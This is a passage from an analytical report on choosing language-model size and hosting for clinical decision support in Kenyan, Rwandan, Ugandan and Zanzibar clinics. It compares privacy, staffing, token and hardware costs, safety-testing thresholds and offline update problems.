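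The article calls MedGemma "lightweight" but does not give its size, which matters a great deal to a clinic. Google offers versions with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. The researchers paid $2.50 an hour to run theirs in the cloud, about the price of renting a large data-centre graphics card, which suggests they used the 27-billion version. It would also be surprising for a 4-billion-parameter model to come so close to o3, since about one in six of the Zanzibar assistant's answers to Kenyan nurses' questions was at least potentially harmful. At 4 bits per parameter, the 27-billion version takes 13.5 GB, which is too much for a phone but fits on a server with one 24 GB card.

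A separate test also suggests that MedGemma-27B is strong for its size. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026) gave ten models open-ended questions about HIV, many of them adapted from the US licensing exam, and used GPT-4o as the main grader. MedGemma-27B came third, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ahead of four open models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, two of which also had medical training.

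As in Rwanda, short answers probably explain part of the clinicians' low scores. The doctors were asked to advise a nurse and wrote a median of 100 words. The models were asked to answer as a professor of primary healthcare, and their median answer lengths ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. Mwaniki and colleagues state that the two tasks were not equivalent and that short answers may reflect sensible assumptions about what a nurse already knows. The physicians who scored the answers agreed with each other only weakly. The comparison among the models is fairer because they all had the same instructions.

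DeepSeek-R1 did well too, but of the two open models in the study, only MedGemma is small enough to run inside a Kenyan hospital.

### Patient privacy and data law

A hospital that runs a model on its own computer does not have to send patients' notes to an outside company that could store them, and it can keep a complete record of what the model received and answered. Mwaniki and colleagues point out that closed models send data to external servers, which makes audits difficult and can conflict with local law. Kenya's Data Protection Act, for example, treats health information as sensitive and sets conditions for sending it abroad. In Lausanne, self-hosting was the only way to use a language model on patient records.

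Open weights do not by themselves protect patients' privacy. Both the Kenyan and the Toronto researchers ran open models on outside companies' computers. That was harmless because they used written vignettes and published case reports, but a clinic that did the same with real notes would be sharing patients' data, just as it would with a closed model. With an open model, though, the clinic would have more suppliers to choose from, perhaps including one in its own country.

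Another option is to remove identifying details and then use a cloud model, as Penda does when it leaves out the patient's name. A name is easy to remove when it has its own box in the record and much harder when it appears in the middle of a note. In Lausanne, the best small language models scored 0.34 out of 1 at finding identifying details, while an older and much smaller program that the hospital had trained on 3,010 of its own documents scored 0.94. Even that program was weaker on addresses, at 0.79. A hospital that wants to remove these details from its notes should therefore train a program for that one job, which requires staff to mark up thousands of documents first. Even with her name removed, a patient in a village may be identifiable from her age, job and rare disease.

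Even when data stays in the building, the law still requires the hospital to have a lawful reason to use the notes, limit who can read them and protect them from theft. The hospital can no longer leave any of this to a cloud company, which is why the World Bank warns about badly run local systems.

Aletheia reduces the risk by collecting very little. A saved case consists of symptoms, their duration, and the patient's age group and sex, and the program checks any free text for identifying details before saving. It never connects to a network after installation. If someone steals the laptop, little on it should connect a case with a person. Because the program stays offline, its developers cannot correct a fault remotely or learn what advice it has given. Someone would have to take a new copy to every clinic to fix a fault.

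### Staff and security

According to Munim and colleagues, a hospital that hosts its own model has to keep the hardware running, connect the model securely to its records and monitor the model's behaviour. Someone has to install security updates, encrypt the disks, close the accounts of staff who leave, make backups and replace failed parts. Connecting a server to the record system also gives attackers a new way in, and they could take every patient's file at once, whereas a stolen laptop exposes only what is stored on it.

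Testing the model requires a different set of people. Xu and Pythoud recommend that each hospital define the task and the errors that matter, collect its own real cases, have experts assess the answers, and study the failures before deciding whether to use the model. In Lausanne, this involved data scientists, the IT department and doctors from several specialties, and the paper has 22 authors. The hospital would have to repeat much of this work for every new model.

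No dispensary and few district hospitals could do this testing themselves. A ministry could do it once, at a teaching hospital, and send the approved model to all its clinics, provided the test cases came from clinics like theirs. Each site would then need only someone who can keep the machine working and secure. A single server at a district hospital would need one trained technician and a replacement when the technician is away, while 500 laptops in 500 clinics would need a team with vehicles, spare machines and a list of which version each clinic has.

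## What a consultation costs on a phone, a local server and a cloud service

Cloud providers charge for each token, so the bill rises with every consultation. To run a model on a phone or a local server, the clinic pays for the hardware in advance, and each answer then costs almost nothing. Which option is cheaper depends on how many consultations the hardware is used for.

### The break-even number of consultations

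The comparison needs three formulas:

cloud cost per year = consultations × price per consultation

device cost per year = extra price of a capable device ÷ years of life + extra power and upkeep

break-even consultations = device cost per year ÷ cloud price per consultation

Only the extra price of the device counts, because a clinic needs some kind of phone or computer to reach a cloud model too.

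A clinic that sees 30 patients a day for 300 days a year has 9,000 consultations. The cloud model would cost $360 a year at $0.04 per consultation, the cost of GPT-4o in the Nairobi trial, or about $40 a year at $0.0044, the average cost of an answer in Kinyarwanda in the Rwandan study. If a phone that can run a 4-billion-parameter model costs an extra $80 a year, it is cheaper than the cloud model above 2,000 consultations a year at the Nairobi price, or above about 18,000 at the Rwandan price.

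The $80 would be right for a $200 phone that replaces the $40 smartphone in ICTworks' comparison and lasts two years. The $200 is only an illustration, since prices differ between countries and change quickly, and a programme should use local quotes. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Extra price of the phone | Years of life | Extra cost per year | Break-even at $0.04 | Break-even at $0.0044 |
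|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 4 | $20 | 500 | 4,500 |
| $160 | 4 | $40 | 1,000 | 9,100 |
| $160 | 2 | $80 | 2,000 | 18,200 |
| $260 | 2 | $130 | 3,250 | 29,500 |

These numbers are per phone, so if three nurses share a clinic's 9,000 consultations and each has a phone, each phone handles only 3,000. A community health worker who asks one question every working day would spend about $1 a year on the cloud model, so a phone that adds $80 a year would cost about 75 times as much.

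The Rwandan price is also the fairer one to compare with a phone, because the Zanzibar assistant answers one question at a time, as the models in Rwanda did. The $0.04 in Nairobi paid for a tool that checked the notes several times during each visit, which would take a phone more than five minutes of computing. At the Rwandan price, a phone that adds $80 a year would have to answer 60 questions a day to break even.

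### Why a visit in Nairobi cost nine times as much as an answer in Rwanda

OpenAI calculates the charge for using its models like this:

token charge = input tokens × input price + cached input tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price

Input tokens are everything the clinic's software sends to the model, including standing instructions. Cached tokens are repeated text that the provider has stored from an earlier call and charges less for. Output tokens are the model's reply.

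Most of the difference between the two costs comes from the number of calls. In Penda's 2025 study the tool responded seven or eight times per visit. If it did the same in the later trial, each call cost about half a cent ($0.04 ÷ 7.5 = $0.0053), close to the cost of one Rwandan answer.

The costs per call are similar because differences in model prices and output length roughly cancel out. Penda used only GPT-4o, at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The Rwandan figure is an average over GPT-4o and two cheaper models, o3-mini ($1.10 and $4.40) and Gemini 2 Flash ($0.50 and $2), according to *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*. But the Rwandan answers were long, and output costs four times as much as input with all three models. Penda's tool sent long instructions and received short alerts, which Agweyu and colleagues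 limited to 1,024 tokens.

In the Rwandan study, an answer in Kinyarwanda cost about $0.008 with GPT-4o and $0.0016 with Gemini, assuming the three models used similar numbers of tokens. The doctors gave Gemini, the cheapest of the three, the highest scores in English.

### Cloud prices in late 2026

Some newer models have raised these costs and others have lowered them. To compare them, suppose that a visit like those in Nairobi uses 11,000 input tokens and 1,250 output tokens, and that an answer like those in Rwanda uses 500 input tokens and 680 output tokens. These estimates were chosen to reproduce the measured costs of $0.04 per visit and $0.0044 per answer at the prices of the time.

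| Model | Price per million tokens (input, output) | 9,000 Nairobi-style visits | 9,000 Rwandan-style answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8, $40 | $1,242 | $281 |
| GPT-4o | $2.50, $10 | $360 | $72 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2, $10 | $311 | $70 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | $1.50, $7.50 | $233 | $53 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30, $2.50 | $58 | $17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10, $0.50 | $16 | $4 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion), hosted | $0.12, $0.37 | $16 | $3 |
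| gpt-oss-20b, hosted | $0.03, $0.14 | $5 | $1 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion), hosted | $0.04, $0.08 | $5 | Under $1 |

*OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs* (Franzen, 2026) gives the prices of GPT-6 Sol and Luna. The GPT-4o price comes from OpenAI's *Pricing*, and the prices of the two Gemini models come from Google. The other four prices come from price trackers. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the price of OpenAI's most capable model, while *Google AI pricing* and *OpenAI API pricing* list the prices of the open-weight models, which cloud companies run for their customers. The open-weight prices are some months older than the rest.

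The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against the argument that small models on phones save money. A cloud company could run a 4-billion-parameter model for about $5 a year per clinic, compared with $80 for a better phone. The cloud is cheaper because thousands of customers share each graphics card in a data centre. A phone, however, can run the model without a signal.

The table leaves out some charges. Many newer models reason in writing before they answer, and Google charges for these hidden tokens as output. If GPT-6.2 Astra wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning per call, 9,000 Nairobi-style visits would cost another $2,700 a year. With GPT-6 Luna, the same reasoning would add $34. When a tool sends the same instructions with every call, caching can cut the price of that text to a tenth of the normal rate on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, but only to half on GPT-4o.

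OpenAI charges $0.0045 a minute for transcription, so transcribing a one-minute spoken question costs about as much as an average Rwandan answer and more than ten times as much as an answer from GPT-6 Luna. If a small speech model were accurate enough in the local language, the phone could transcribe the question at no charge and send only the text.

Google also offers some models for free, but it uses what free users send to improve its products. A clinic should not send patients' notes on those terms to save $16 a year.

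### A server shared between clinics

A local server costs more than a phone, but many people can share it. Suppose a computer with a 24 GB graphics card, a backup battery and voltage protection costs $4,000 and lasts four years. Electricity adds $270 a year (4.5 kilowatt-hours a day at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour), and technician visits and spare parts add $700 a year. The total is about $2,000 a year. These prices are illustrative.

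| Clinics sharing the server | Consultations per year | Cost per consultation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | $0.22 |
| 5 | 45,000 | $0.044 |
| 10 | 90,000 | $0.022 |
| 40 | 360,000 | $0.0056 |

If only one clinic uses the local server, each consultation costs more than five times as much as it did with GPT-4o in Nairobi. The costs are equal at 50,000 consultations a year, the volume of five or six clinics or one hospital with about 170 outpatients a day.

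The server would run a mid-sized model such as Gemma 4, though, so a better comparison is the price of renting the same model by the token. Renting it costs about $0.0018 per Nairobi-style visit, so the server would break even at 1.1 million visits a year, or about 125 clinics. One graphics card might be too slow to serve that many. A card that reads 900 GB per second can produce about 50 tokens per second from an 18 GB model, so the 1,250 tokens for a visit take 25 seconds. Handling one request at a time nonstop, it could serve about 1,300 visits in a nine-hour day, or 43 clinics. It can process several requests together, which raises the limit, but patients also tend to arrive at the same time in the morning.

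Clinics that share a server need a connection to it, and they could probably use that connection to reach the cheaper cloud version, so the server is hard to justify on cost alone. A hospital might still want one to keep patients' records in the building or to continue working when its internet connection fails, and a busy hospital would pay only a few cents per patient for this.

Renting a whole graphics card in the cloud for nine hours a day, 300 days a year, costs $6,750 at the $2.50 an hour that the Kenyan researchers paid to run MedGemma. That is more than three times the annual cost of the local server. Whether the card is local or rented, it costs the same when no one is using it, so it needs many users to keep the cost per consultation low.

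### Mobile data and electricity

Text consultations use so little mobile data that its price hardly matters. At 10 kilobytes per question and answer, 9,000 consultations use 90 megabytes a year, which would cost $0.45 at an illustrative price of $5 per gigabyte. The app itself uses some data, and a tool like the one used in Nairobi sends notes several times per visit, but even ten times as much data would cost $4.50. Sending a compressed 200-kilobyte photo with every consultation would add $9 a year.

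An offline model can use more data than a cloud one. Installing the Zanzibar assistant means downloading about 4.3 GB, as much data as 430,000 text exchanges with a cloud model, or 48 years of consultations at this clinic. At $5 per gigabyte, the download would cost about $21 per phone. Copying the files from a memory card avoids this charge but adds staff time and travel.

An internet connection is expensive where no mobile network exists. If a satellite link cost $50 a month, it would add $600 a year, or almost seven cents per consultation. A phone running its own model would then be much cheaper than any cloud service, unless the clinic also needed the link for its records or for calls to the hospital.

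Electricity matters little for phones but a great deal for servers. If a phone draws 5 watts for the 43 seconds that the Zanzibar assistant needs, it uses about 0.06 watt-hours per answer. Thirty answers a day would use less than a tenth of a full charge. Seven or eight answers for each of 30 patients a day would use about two-thirds of a charge. That electricity would cost less than a dollar a year, though the nurse would have to charge the phone every day. A laptop that draws 30 watts while it runs Aletheia's three stages would use a little over one watt-hour per patient, so 100 patients would require about two full laptop batteries.

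The server uses 4.5 kilowatt-hours a day however many questions it answers. At a clinic with 30 patients a day, that is 150 watt-hours per patient, several hundred times as much as a phone would use for the same number of answers. If 40 such clinics share the server, the energy per patient falls to about 4 watt-hours. At a clinic with solar panels, the server would need extra panels and batteries, which would probably cost more than the $270 a year for grid power.

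With a cloud model, the provider pays for the electricity and includes it in the price. One Nairobi-style call to GPT-6 Luna costs about $0.0002, which would buy roughly 3 watt-hours at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. Unless OpenAI sells the model at a loss, the call must use less than that.

### Falling token prices and rising phone prices

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures how quickly the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming is falling. It calculates that cost by multiplying token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on the tests. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost fell by a factor of five to ten a year.

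Prices fell much more slowly for easier tasks. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold. None of the tests was medical, so the price of good clinical advice may have changed differently.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, tracked the price per token within three price classes and found a slower decline. The price halved every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, with no clear trend for the most expensive. The trend explained only about a fifth of the price variation among cheap models. Du also sorted the models by price before measuring how prices changed, which can distort the result. The two studies are compatible because a cheap model in 2026 is far better than a cheap model was in 2024, as well as somewhat cheaper, so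 the price of matching the older model's performance has fallen much further than the price per token.

OpenAI's prices fell unusually fast in 2026. In July, three weeks after launching GPT-5.6 Luna, it cut the model's price by about 80%, from about $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. In September GPT-6 Luna replaced GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.10. OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6 Luna matches the leading models of a year earlier for about 6% of the price, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*. OpenAI chose the comparison, but the implied price drop is close to what Gundlach and colleagues found for high scores.

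These trends favour the cloud over hardware that a clinic must buy years in advance. At constant prices, 9,000 Nairobi-style visits a year would cost $1,440 over four years. If the clinic switched each year to a model of the same ability at a fifth of the previous year's price, the total would be about $450. With the same yearly switch, Rwandan-style answers would cost about $50 over four years, compared with $320 for phones that add $80 a year.

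A clinic gets these savings only if it changes models, because GPT-4o's price per token is the same as when the Rwandan researchers calculated their costs. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Luna would save each clinic about $344 a year, but the programme would first have to test the new model. If doctors checked 1,000 answers for about $9,000, the savings would cover that cost in about a year for a programme with 26 clinics and in about 26 years for a single clinic.

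A clinic that always uses the best model will not pay less over time either. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models on these tests rises by a factor of three to 18 a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. There are exceptions, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra did two months earlier. OpenAI also promises better results with fewer output tokens in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. However, GPT-6.2 Astra still costs over three times as much per token as GPT-4o.

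Better software helps phones and local servers too. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a threefold annual fall in cost to better algorithms, after allowing for cheaper chips and stronger competition. On a phone, this progress means a better model of the same size, such as Gemma 4 in place of Gemma 3n, which the clinic can install without buying anything. But part of the progress comes from mixture-of-experts designs, which help a data centre much more than a phone because they reduce computation but not memory use.

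Memory chips have become much more expensive, which makes phones that run their own models more expensive too. If this raised the extra price of a capable phone from $160 to $210, the break-even at the Rwandan price would rise from about 18,000 answers to 24,000. Cloud companies also have to buy memory, but they spread its cost over far more users.

Cloud prices could rise again. OpenAI, for example, describes its current price for GPT-5.6 Sol as promotional. A clinic that runs a model on its own phones would avoid any increase, but the risk is smaller than it was when one company dominated the market. Du estimates that OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% in three years. Any company can also host an open-weight model, so a programme that uses one can change supplier without switching models and repeating its tests.

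### Costs that do not depend on the model's size

Whichever model a programme chooses, it has to train staff, connect the tool to patients' records, answer calls for help and check the advice. Total cost of ownership includes all of this:

total cost per year = shared programme costs + clinics × yearly cost per clinic + consultations × cost per consultation

A programme pays shared costs, such as software development and testing, once for all its clinics. Each clinic also has yearly costs for devices, connections, training and repairs. The cost per consultation includes tokens, staff time and any checking of individual answers.

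In the Rwandan study, a local test collection of 5,422 questions and answers cost between $30,000 and $39,000 in fees alone, or about $6 to $7 per question. The researchers paid nurses about $0.48 for each question they screened, linguists $1.13 for each one they reviewed, and clinicians $3.80 to $5.43 per answer. That total is roughly half of what a year of answers would cost for all of Rwanda's community health workers. A ministry can use the same collection to test a small model, a large one and every later version of each.

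Testing an open-weight model may cost the programme more than testing a closed one. Van der Boor and van der Boor point out that the developer of a closed model remains responsible for much of its safety testing, while an organisation that downloads and adapts an open model takes on that responsibility. They also note that the price per token excludes safety testing and integration. If testing costs $9,000, each clinic's share is $90 across 100 clinics, which is more than the phone in the main example adds in a year, or $9 across 1,000 clinics.

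Another model could do some of the checking overnight. At OpenAI's half-price rate for work that can wait, GPT-6 Astra could read 1,500 tokens of notes and advice and write a 300-token verdict for about $0.015. Checking all 9,000 consultations this way would cost $135 a year, compared with over $80,000 for a doctor at the Rwandan rate. Doctors would still have to test the checking model, and its verdict would arrive after the patient had gone home.

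Slow answers cost money too. If a nurse's time costs $3 an hour (another illustrative figure), waiting 43 seconds for a phone's answer costs $0.036, about eight times as much as the average Rwandan answer. At 9,000 consultations a year, the waiting would cost about $320. The nurse can use some of that time to examine the patient, but a programme that ignores waiting time may choose the phone to save $40 in tokens and lose more than that in nurses' time.

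A supplier's price may also have little to do with the cost of computing. Rethink Priorities' *AI for Health* reports that RxAll, a company founded in Nigeria, charges $6,000 for a handheld scanner that detects poor-quality medicines, plus $300 a month for access to its online reference library. The subscription alone costs ten times as much as GPT-4o would for 9,000 visits. The scanner does a different job, but a health ministry that buys a finished clinical assistant could face a similar mark-up, whatever the model's size.

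### Value for money

Agweyu and colleagues did not calculate the total cost of ownership in the Nairobi trial, and published estimates of the value of such tools are very rough. In late 2025, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, modelled the cost-effectiveness of selected health organisations that use AI, and its estimates varied by a factor of more than 1,000. Tools that support clinical decisions looked most promising in poorer countries, where better referrals could prevent many deaths. But most programmes also introduced new equipment, training or ways of working, and Rethink Priorities did not try to separate the effect of the AI from that of the other changes. Its results therefore give no reason to prefer a phone, a server or the cloud.

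Its models suggest that treating more patients often produces more benefit than improving accuracy, at least where staff time is the main limit, so speed is especially valuable. A tool that adds three minutes to each visit could do harm in a crowded clinic even if its advice is good, because some patients would leave without being seen.

Horizon 1000's $50,000 per clinic, part of it in services, gives a rough idea of the total cost. If the programme lasts three years, that is about $16,700 a year, or $1.85 per consultation at 9,000 consultations a year. GPT-4o's tokens would make up about 2% of this. A mature programme would probably cost less.

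The Nairobi trial's best estimate is that the tool avoids five treatment failures per 1,000 patients. At $1.85 per patient, the programme would then pay $370 for each failure avoided. It would pay about $140 at the favourable end of the trial's range, but at the other end the tool would avoid no failures.

If a free, smaller model replaced GPT-4o and every other cost stayed the same, the cost of treating 1,000 patients would fall from $1,850 to $1,810. But if the free model avoided four failures instead of five, the cost per failure avoided would rise from $370 to about $450. Where a clinic can use either model, the free one would have to keep about 98% of GPT-4o's benefit to offer better value, so even a small loss of quality would outweigh the saving on tokens.

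## Choosing a model size for a particular clinic

The main systems and studies differ in much more than the number of parameters:

| System or study | Model size | Where the model runs | Connection needed | Language | Who checks the answer | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAM-AI, Zanzibar | 4 billion | Phone or tablet | None once installed | English | Nurse | Weak: other models graded its answers to written cases |
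| HelpMum's assistant, Nigeria | 2 billion | Phone | None to answer, some to synchronise records | English | Mother, carer or community health worker | Fairly weak: clinicians rated 150 answers |
| Aletheia, Uganda | 3 billion | Laptop | None | English | Clinical officer | Very weak: ten cases much like its training examples |
| Open models in Lausanne | 8 to 24 billion | Hospital server | Hospital network | French | Hospital doctor | Moderate: real records, but only ten cases on treatment |
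| Rwandan advice study | Mostly large | Mostly cloud | Signal for each question | Kinyarwanda and English | Community health worker | Moderate: doctors rated answers to 506 questions |
| AI Consult, Kenya | Large (GPT-4o) | Cloud | Throughout the visit | English | Clinical officer | Strong: a randomised trial, with no clear benefit to patients |

For every system in the table, the person who asks the question is also the only one who checks the answer before anyone acts on it. HelpMum's assistant is barred from diagnosing and prescribing, with good reason, because that person may be a mother with no training. The evidence is strongest for the system that needs the best internet connection and weakest for those that need no connection. No two systems were given the same test, so the table cannot rank the models, and a health ministry has to run its own test.

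### From the task to the model

The choice of model size should start with the task and the worst harm a wrong answer could cause. A wrong vaccination date means a wasted journey, while a wrong dose of gentamicin can injure a newborn for life. Okenla and colleagues sort questions for HelpMum's assistant into four levels (routine, unclear, possible warning sign and emergency) and set a required response for each. In an emergency, the assistant must tell the user to get care in person before it explains anything else. A programme can write a similar list for its own clinics, including the answers that would be dangerous at each level.

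Some tasks do not need a language model. MAM-AI's developers mention the Safe Delivery App, an offline collection of fixed text, animations and videos for birth attendants. In a randomised trial in Ethiopia, the app more than doubled their skills in managing heavy bleeding after birth. This result shows better skills rather than fewer deaths, but no offline language model has a comparable result.

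The programme should next measure power and connection in the consulting room. A phone that sends a short message every 15 minutes, day and night, for two weeks will show how often a cloud model would have been available. The timing of failures matters as well as their number, because a signal that drops in every storm will be missing when the road to the hospital is flooded.

The remaining candidates then need a test on local cases. The study of Kenyan nurses' questions by Mwaniki and colleagues shows a good way to build one. Nurses wrote 7,606 cases, doctors removed the unsuitable ones, and the researchers selected at most 46 from each of 12 areas of care so that common complaints did not crowd out newborn emergencies. The doctors also removed incomplete cases, but a ministry should keep these because real questions are often incomplete. PATH plans to publish sets of questions and answers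 from Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, which would save other programmes some of this work.

The test cases should be in the language and spelling that health workers use. The test should use the compressed model file that the clinics will receive, because several studies cited by Miranda and colleagues found that compression lowers quality in languages other than English. It should also run on the type of phone the clinics will use, because MAM-AI's developers warn that identical weights may give different answers on another phone's chip.

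A second model can do some of the grading, but its overall agreement with doctors is a misleading measure of how well it grades. In the Zanzibar project's check, answers met about 85% of the criteria on which doctors agreed. A grader that passed everything would therefore have agreed with the doctors about 85% of the time and caught no failures. The grader that the developers chose agreed slightly less often (82%) but caught 68% of the failures. It still missed about a third, so clinicians should read every answer to the most dangerous cases.

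### A limit on dangerous answers

The programme should set its limit on dangerous answers before anyone sees which model is most helpful. Otherwise a model that gives fuller, more confident answers is hard to reject, as the Zanzibar developers' choice between two models of the same size showed.

The limit determines how many test cases are necessary. If a model gives dangerous answers at exactly the limit, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − limit)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, the programme needs that chance to be 5% or less:

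(1 − limit)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 ÷ limit

For a limit of 1%, that means about 300 cases with no dangerous answer. If the model gives some, it can still pass, but only on a longer test:

| Dangerous answers found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

A limit of 0.1% on dangerous answers would require about 3,000 test cases without one. Emergencies need a separate test set, since a model could do well on average by answering routine questions correctly. HelpMum's 150 questions include 20 emergencies. A model that handled all 20 correctly could still fail in up to one in seven emergencies.

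Whether a 1% rate of dangerous answers is low enough depends on how often nurses make dangerous mistakes without the model. In a clinic with 9,000 consultations a year, 1% would mean 90 dangerous answers. If staff acted on 58% of them, as Penda's officers did with harmful advice from the first version of AI Consult, about 52 patients a year would be at risk. That would be unacceptable if the nurses rarely made such mistakes alone, but an improvement if they made 200 a year and the model prevented most of them. The programme can test this by having nurses answer the same cases first alone and then with the model.

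Brey, Gitau and colleagues (2026), in *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care*, propose a wider set of five tests: whether a tool helps at the clinician's hardest moment, includes patients whom the records miss, works in ordinary clinics, lets people review and correct its decisions, and protects staff from blame for its mistakes. Failing any one test should slow a tool's expansion. Two of the four authors work for the Gates Foundation, which is paying for much of the expansion of such tools.

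Only models that pass the safety test are worth comparing on helpfulness and cost. Their costs can be compared using the break-even formula, with the cost of testing and supervision added. On a clinic's own hardware, the best choice is usually the smallest model that passes and is helpful enough for the task, because it answers faster, uses less power and runs on more of the phones that staff already have. In the cloud, there is much less reason to choose the smallest model, because a larger, better one may cost a clinic only a few dozen dollars more a year. A programme should pay the difference if the larger model makes fewer dangerous mistakes.

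Sometimes no model will pass. The programme can then narrow the task and test again, or do without a language model.

### A dispensary, a city clinic and a hospital

A dispensary with two Swahili-speaking nurses, 30 patients a day, a small solar power system and no mobile signal would need a small model that runs on a phone or laptop. It couldn't power a server, and it couldn't reach a cloud model without a signal.

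In English, MAM-AI's model comes close to passing a 1% limit on dangerous treatment advice. The grader called one of its 312 answers dangerous, but a second model judged that a false alarm. If it was, the test had just enough cases to show that the model meets the limit. If the error was real, the test needed about 160 more. However, no clinician has confirmed the grades, about one answer in six was at least potentially harmful, and nobody has measured the model's safety in Swahili.

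The dispensary should therefore begin with a narrower tool that combines fixed decision steps, a list of danger signs and a search program that displays the guideline page itself. A small model could explain warning signs to patients if it passed a test in Swahili. This recommendation would change if a newer small model passed the full test, or if the ministry paid for a satellite link, which would let the nurses use a large model and phone the hospital.

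By contrast, a city clinic with electronic records in the cloud and a signal for 98% of its opening hours should use a cloud model. A model on its phones would help only in the other 2%, when staff could not open patients' files anyway. The clinic should choose among cloud models by testing them, and if a cheap one did as well as an expensive one, there would be no reason to pay for the expensive one. If the tool checks notes in the background, the test needs limits on both missed problems and false alarms, because officers stop reading alerts that are usually wrong. If the law required patients' data to stay in the country, the clinic would need an open-weight model from a local data centre.

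The third case is a district hospital with 200 outpatients a day, a technician and a server with one 24 GB graphics card. A model of about 30 billion parameters fits on this server. Even at 60,000 visits a year, renting the same model by the token would be much cheaper than running it on the server, so the hospital needs another reason to run its own, such as privacy law or frequent internet failures.

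The district hospital would need to test the model on its own records to learn which tasks it can use the model for. In Lausanne, small and mid-sized models were good at finding a fact in a long letter but poor at suggesting treatment. If the hospital got the same result, it could still use its server to search records. If the technician left and nobody replaced her, the cloud would be the better choice, even with an unreliable connection.

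### Combining a small model with a larger one

A phone could answer easy questions itself and send hard ones to a larger model. The difficulty is deciding which ones are hard. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 cases are hard, and that the two models give dangerous answers at these illustrative rates:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 10% | 1% |
| Easy cases | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The small model alone gives 14.5 dangerous answers, and the large one alone gives 1.9. If the phone passes 300 cases to the large model, including 80 of the hard ones, the total is about 6.4. If the phone picks the 300 at random, they include only 30 hard ones, and the total is 10.7. The phone can't pass on cases without a signal. If it has no signal half of the time, even the better selection gives about 10.5 dangerous answers, almost as many as random selection gives with a constant signal.

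The best evidence for this arrangement comes from outside medicine. In *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a small local model worked through multi-step tasks and passed about 30% of the steps to a stronger cloud model. This closed over 60% of the gap in success between the two models. But the study could not show that its method of choosing which steps to pass on was better than choosing them at random.

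Medical assistants have no reliable way to choose either. In a test with the older Gemma 3n, the similarity score in MAM-AI's search was no better than guessing at predicting whether the passages would improve an answer. The score is also a poor guide to which passages to leave out. Aletheia's stated probabilities were least accurate for the most dangerous conditions, which most need a second opinion.

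*A Cloud-Edge System for Multimodal Clinical Screening in Resource-Constrained Rural Settings* (2026) tested such a division of work on 100 clinical cases, but the program that directed the work on the local side was Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4, neither of which can run on a clinic's computer. The results therefore don't show whether a small model can recognise its own limits.

If the small model wrongly answers a case itself instead of sending it to the larger model, it can do harm without anyone noticing. For example, a nurse might type that a five-day-old baby is feeding poorly. If the small model treats this as a breastfeeding problem, it gives fluent advice on positioning the baby. But the baby may have a blood infection that needs antibiotics within hours. The nurse sees an ordinary answer, and the larger model's records don't include the case.

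Sending an easy case to the large model costs less than a cent and takes a few seconds. This suggests that a clinic should simply use the large model whenever it has a signal and the small one only when it does not. Much of the research on dividing work between models aims to reduce computing costs, but the savings here are too small to justify the risk of leaving a hard case to the small model. Under this rule, the small model needs to pass the safety test on all the cases it might be used for offline, including the hard ones.

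Fixed rules can add some protection, as Aletheia's screen does for questions about doses. Ordinary software could tell the nurse to call or refer whenever a newborn is feeding poorly or a patient has a convulsion or heavy bleeding, regardless of the model's answer. But a rule based on words can miss a misspelling or an unfamiliar Swahili phrase, so it needs testing just as the model does.

Phones can also use a better model running on a district server. *ConsRoute* (2026) tested a three-level system with a small model on a device, a 14-billion-parameter model on a server with one graphics card, and a large model in the cloud. The system adjusted how it divided questions among the models as a simulated network improved. The test used general questions, and nobody has published a clinical trial of this arrangement. For dispensaries kilometres away, a hospital server adds a second point of failure,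 because they depend on the hospital's power as well as their own connection.

Text and voice services need the least from the clinic. The Nigerian voice line is in a trial, but PATH's programme page lists only its protocol and a press release, not results. A phone line has an advantage over an app because it could transfer a worrying call to a nurse or doctor. Like other mixed systems, it would fail if the model did not identify those calls.

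### Updating and recalling an offline model

When a cloud model has a fault, its operator can correct it for every clinic at once. Agweyu and colleagues report that a configuration error during the Nairobi trial gave some officers in the comparison group access to AI Consult, and that the team promptly found and corrected it. An independent safety board had to receive reports of serious events within 48 hours and could recommend suspending the trial.

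Faults are much harder to correct in offline systems. Suppose 500 phones each answer ten questions a day and a fault affects 1% of the answers, or 50 a day. If supervisors visit each clinic once a month, a correction takes 15 days on average to reach a phone, and the phones give about 750 faulty answers in the meantime. A text message or radio announcement could tell staff sooner to stop asking the tool about a particular drug, so every programme needs a list of who has the tool and how to reach them.

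Walusimbi and colleagues leave updates, rollback and usage reports to a later, multi-site version of Aletheia. Recalling a faulty model would also require deleting the answers Aletheia has saved for reuse, because replacing the model would leave them in place.

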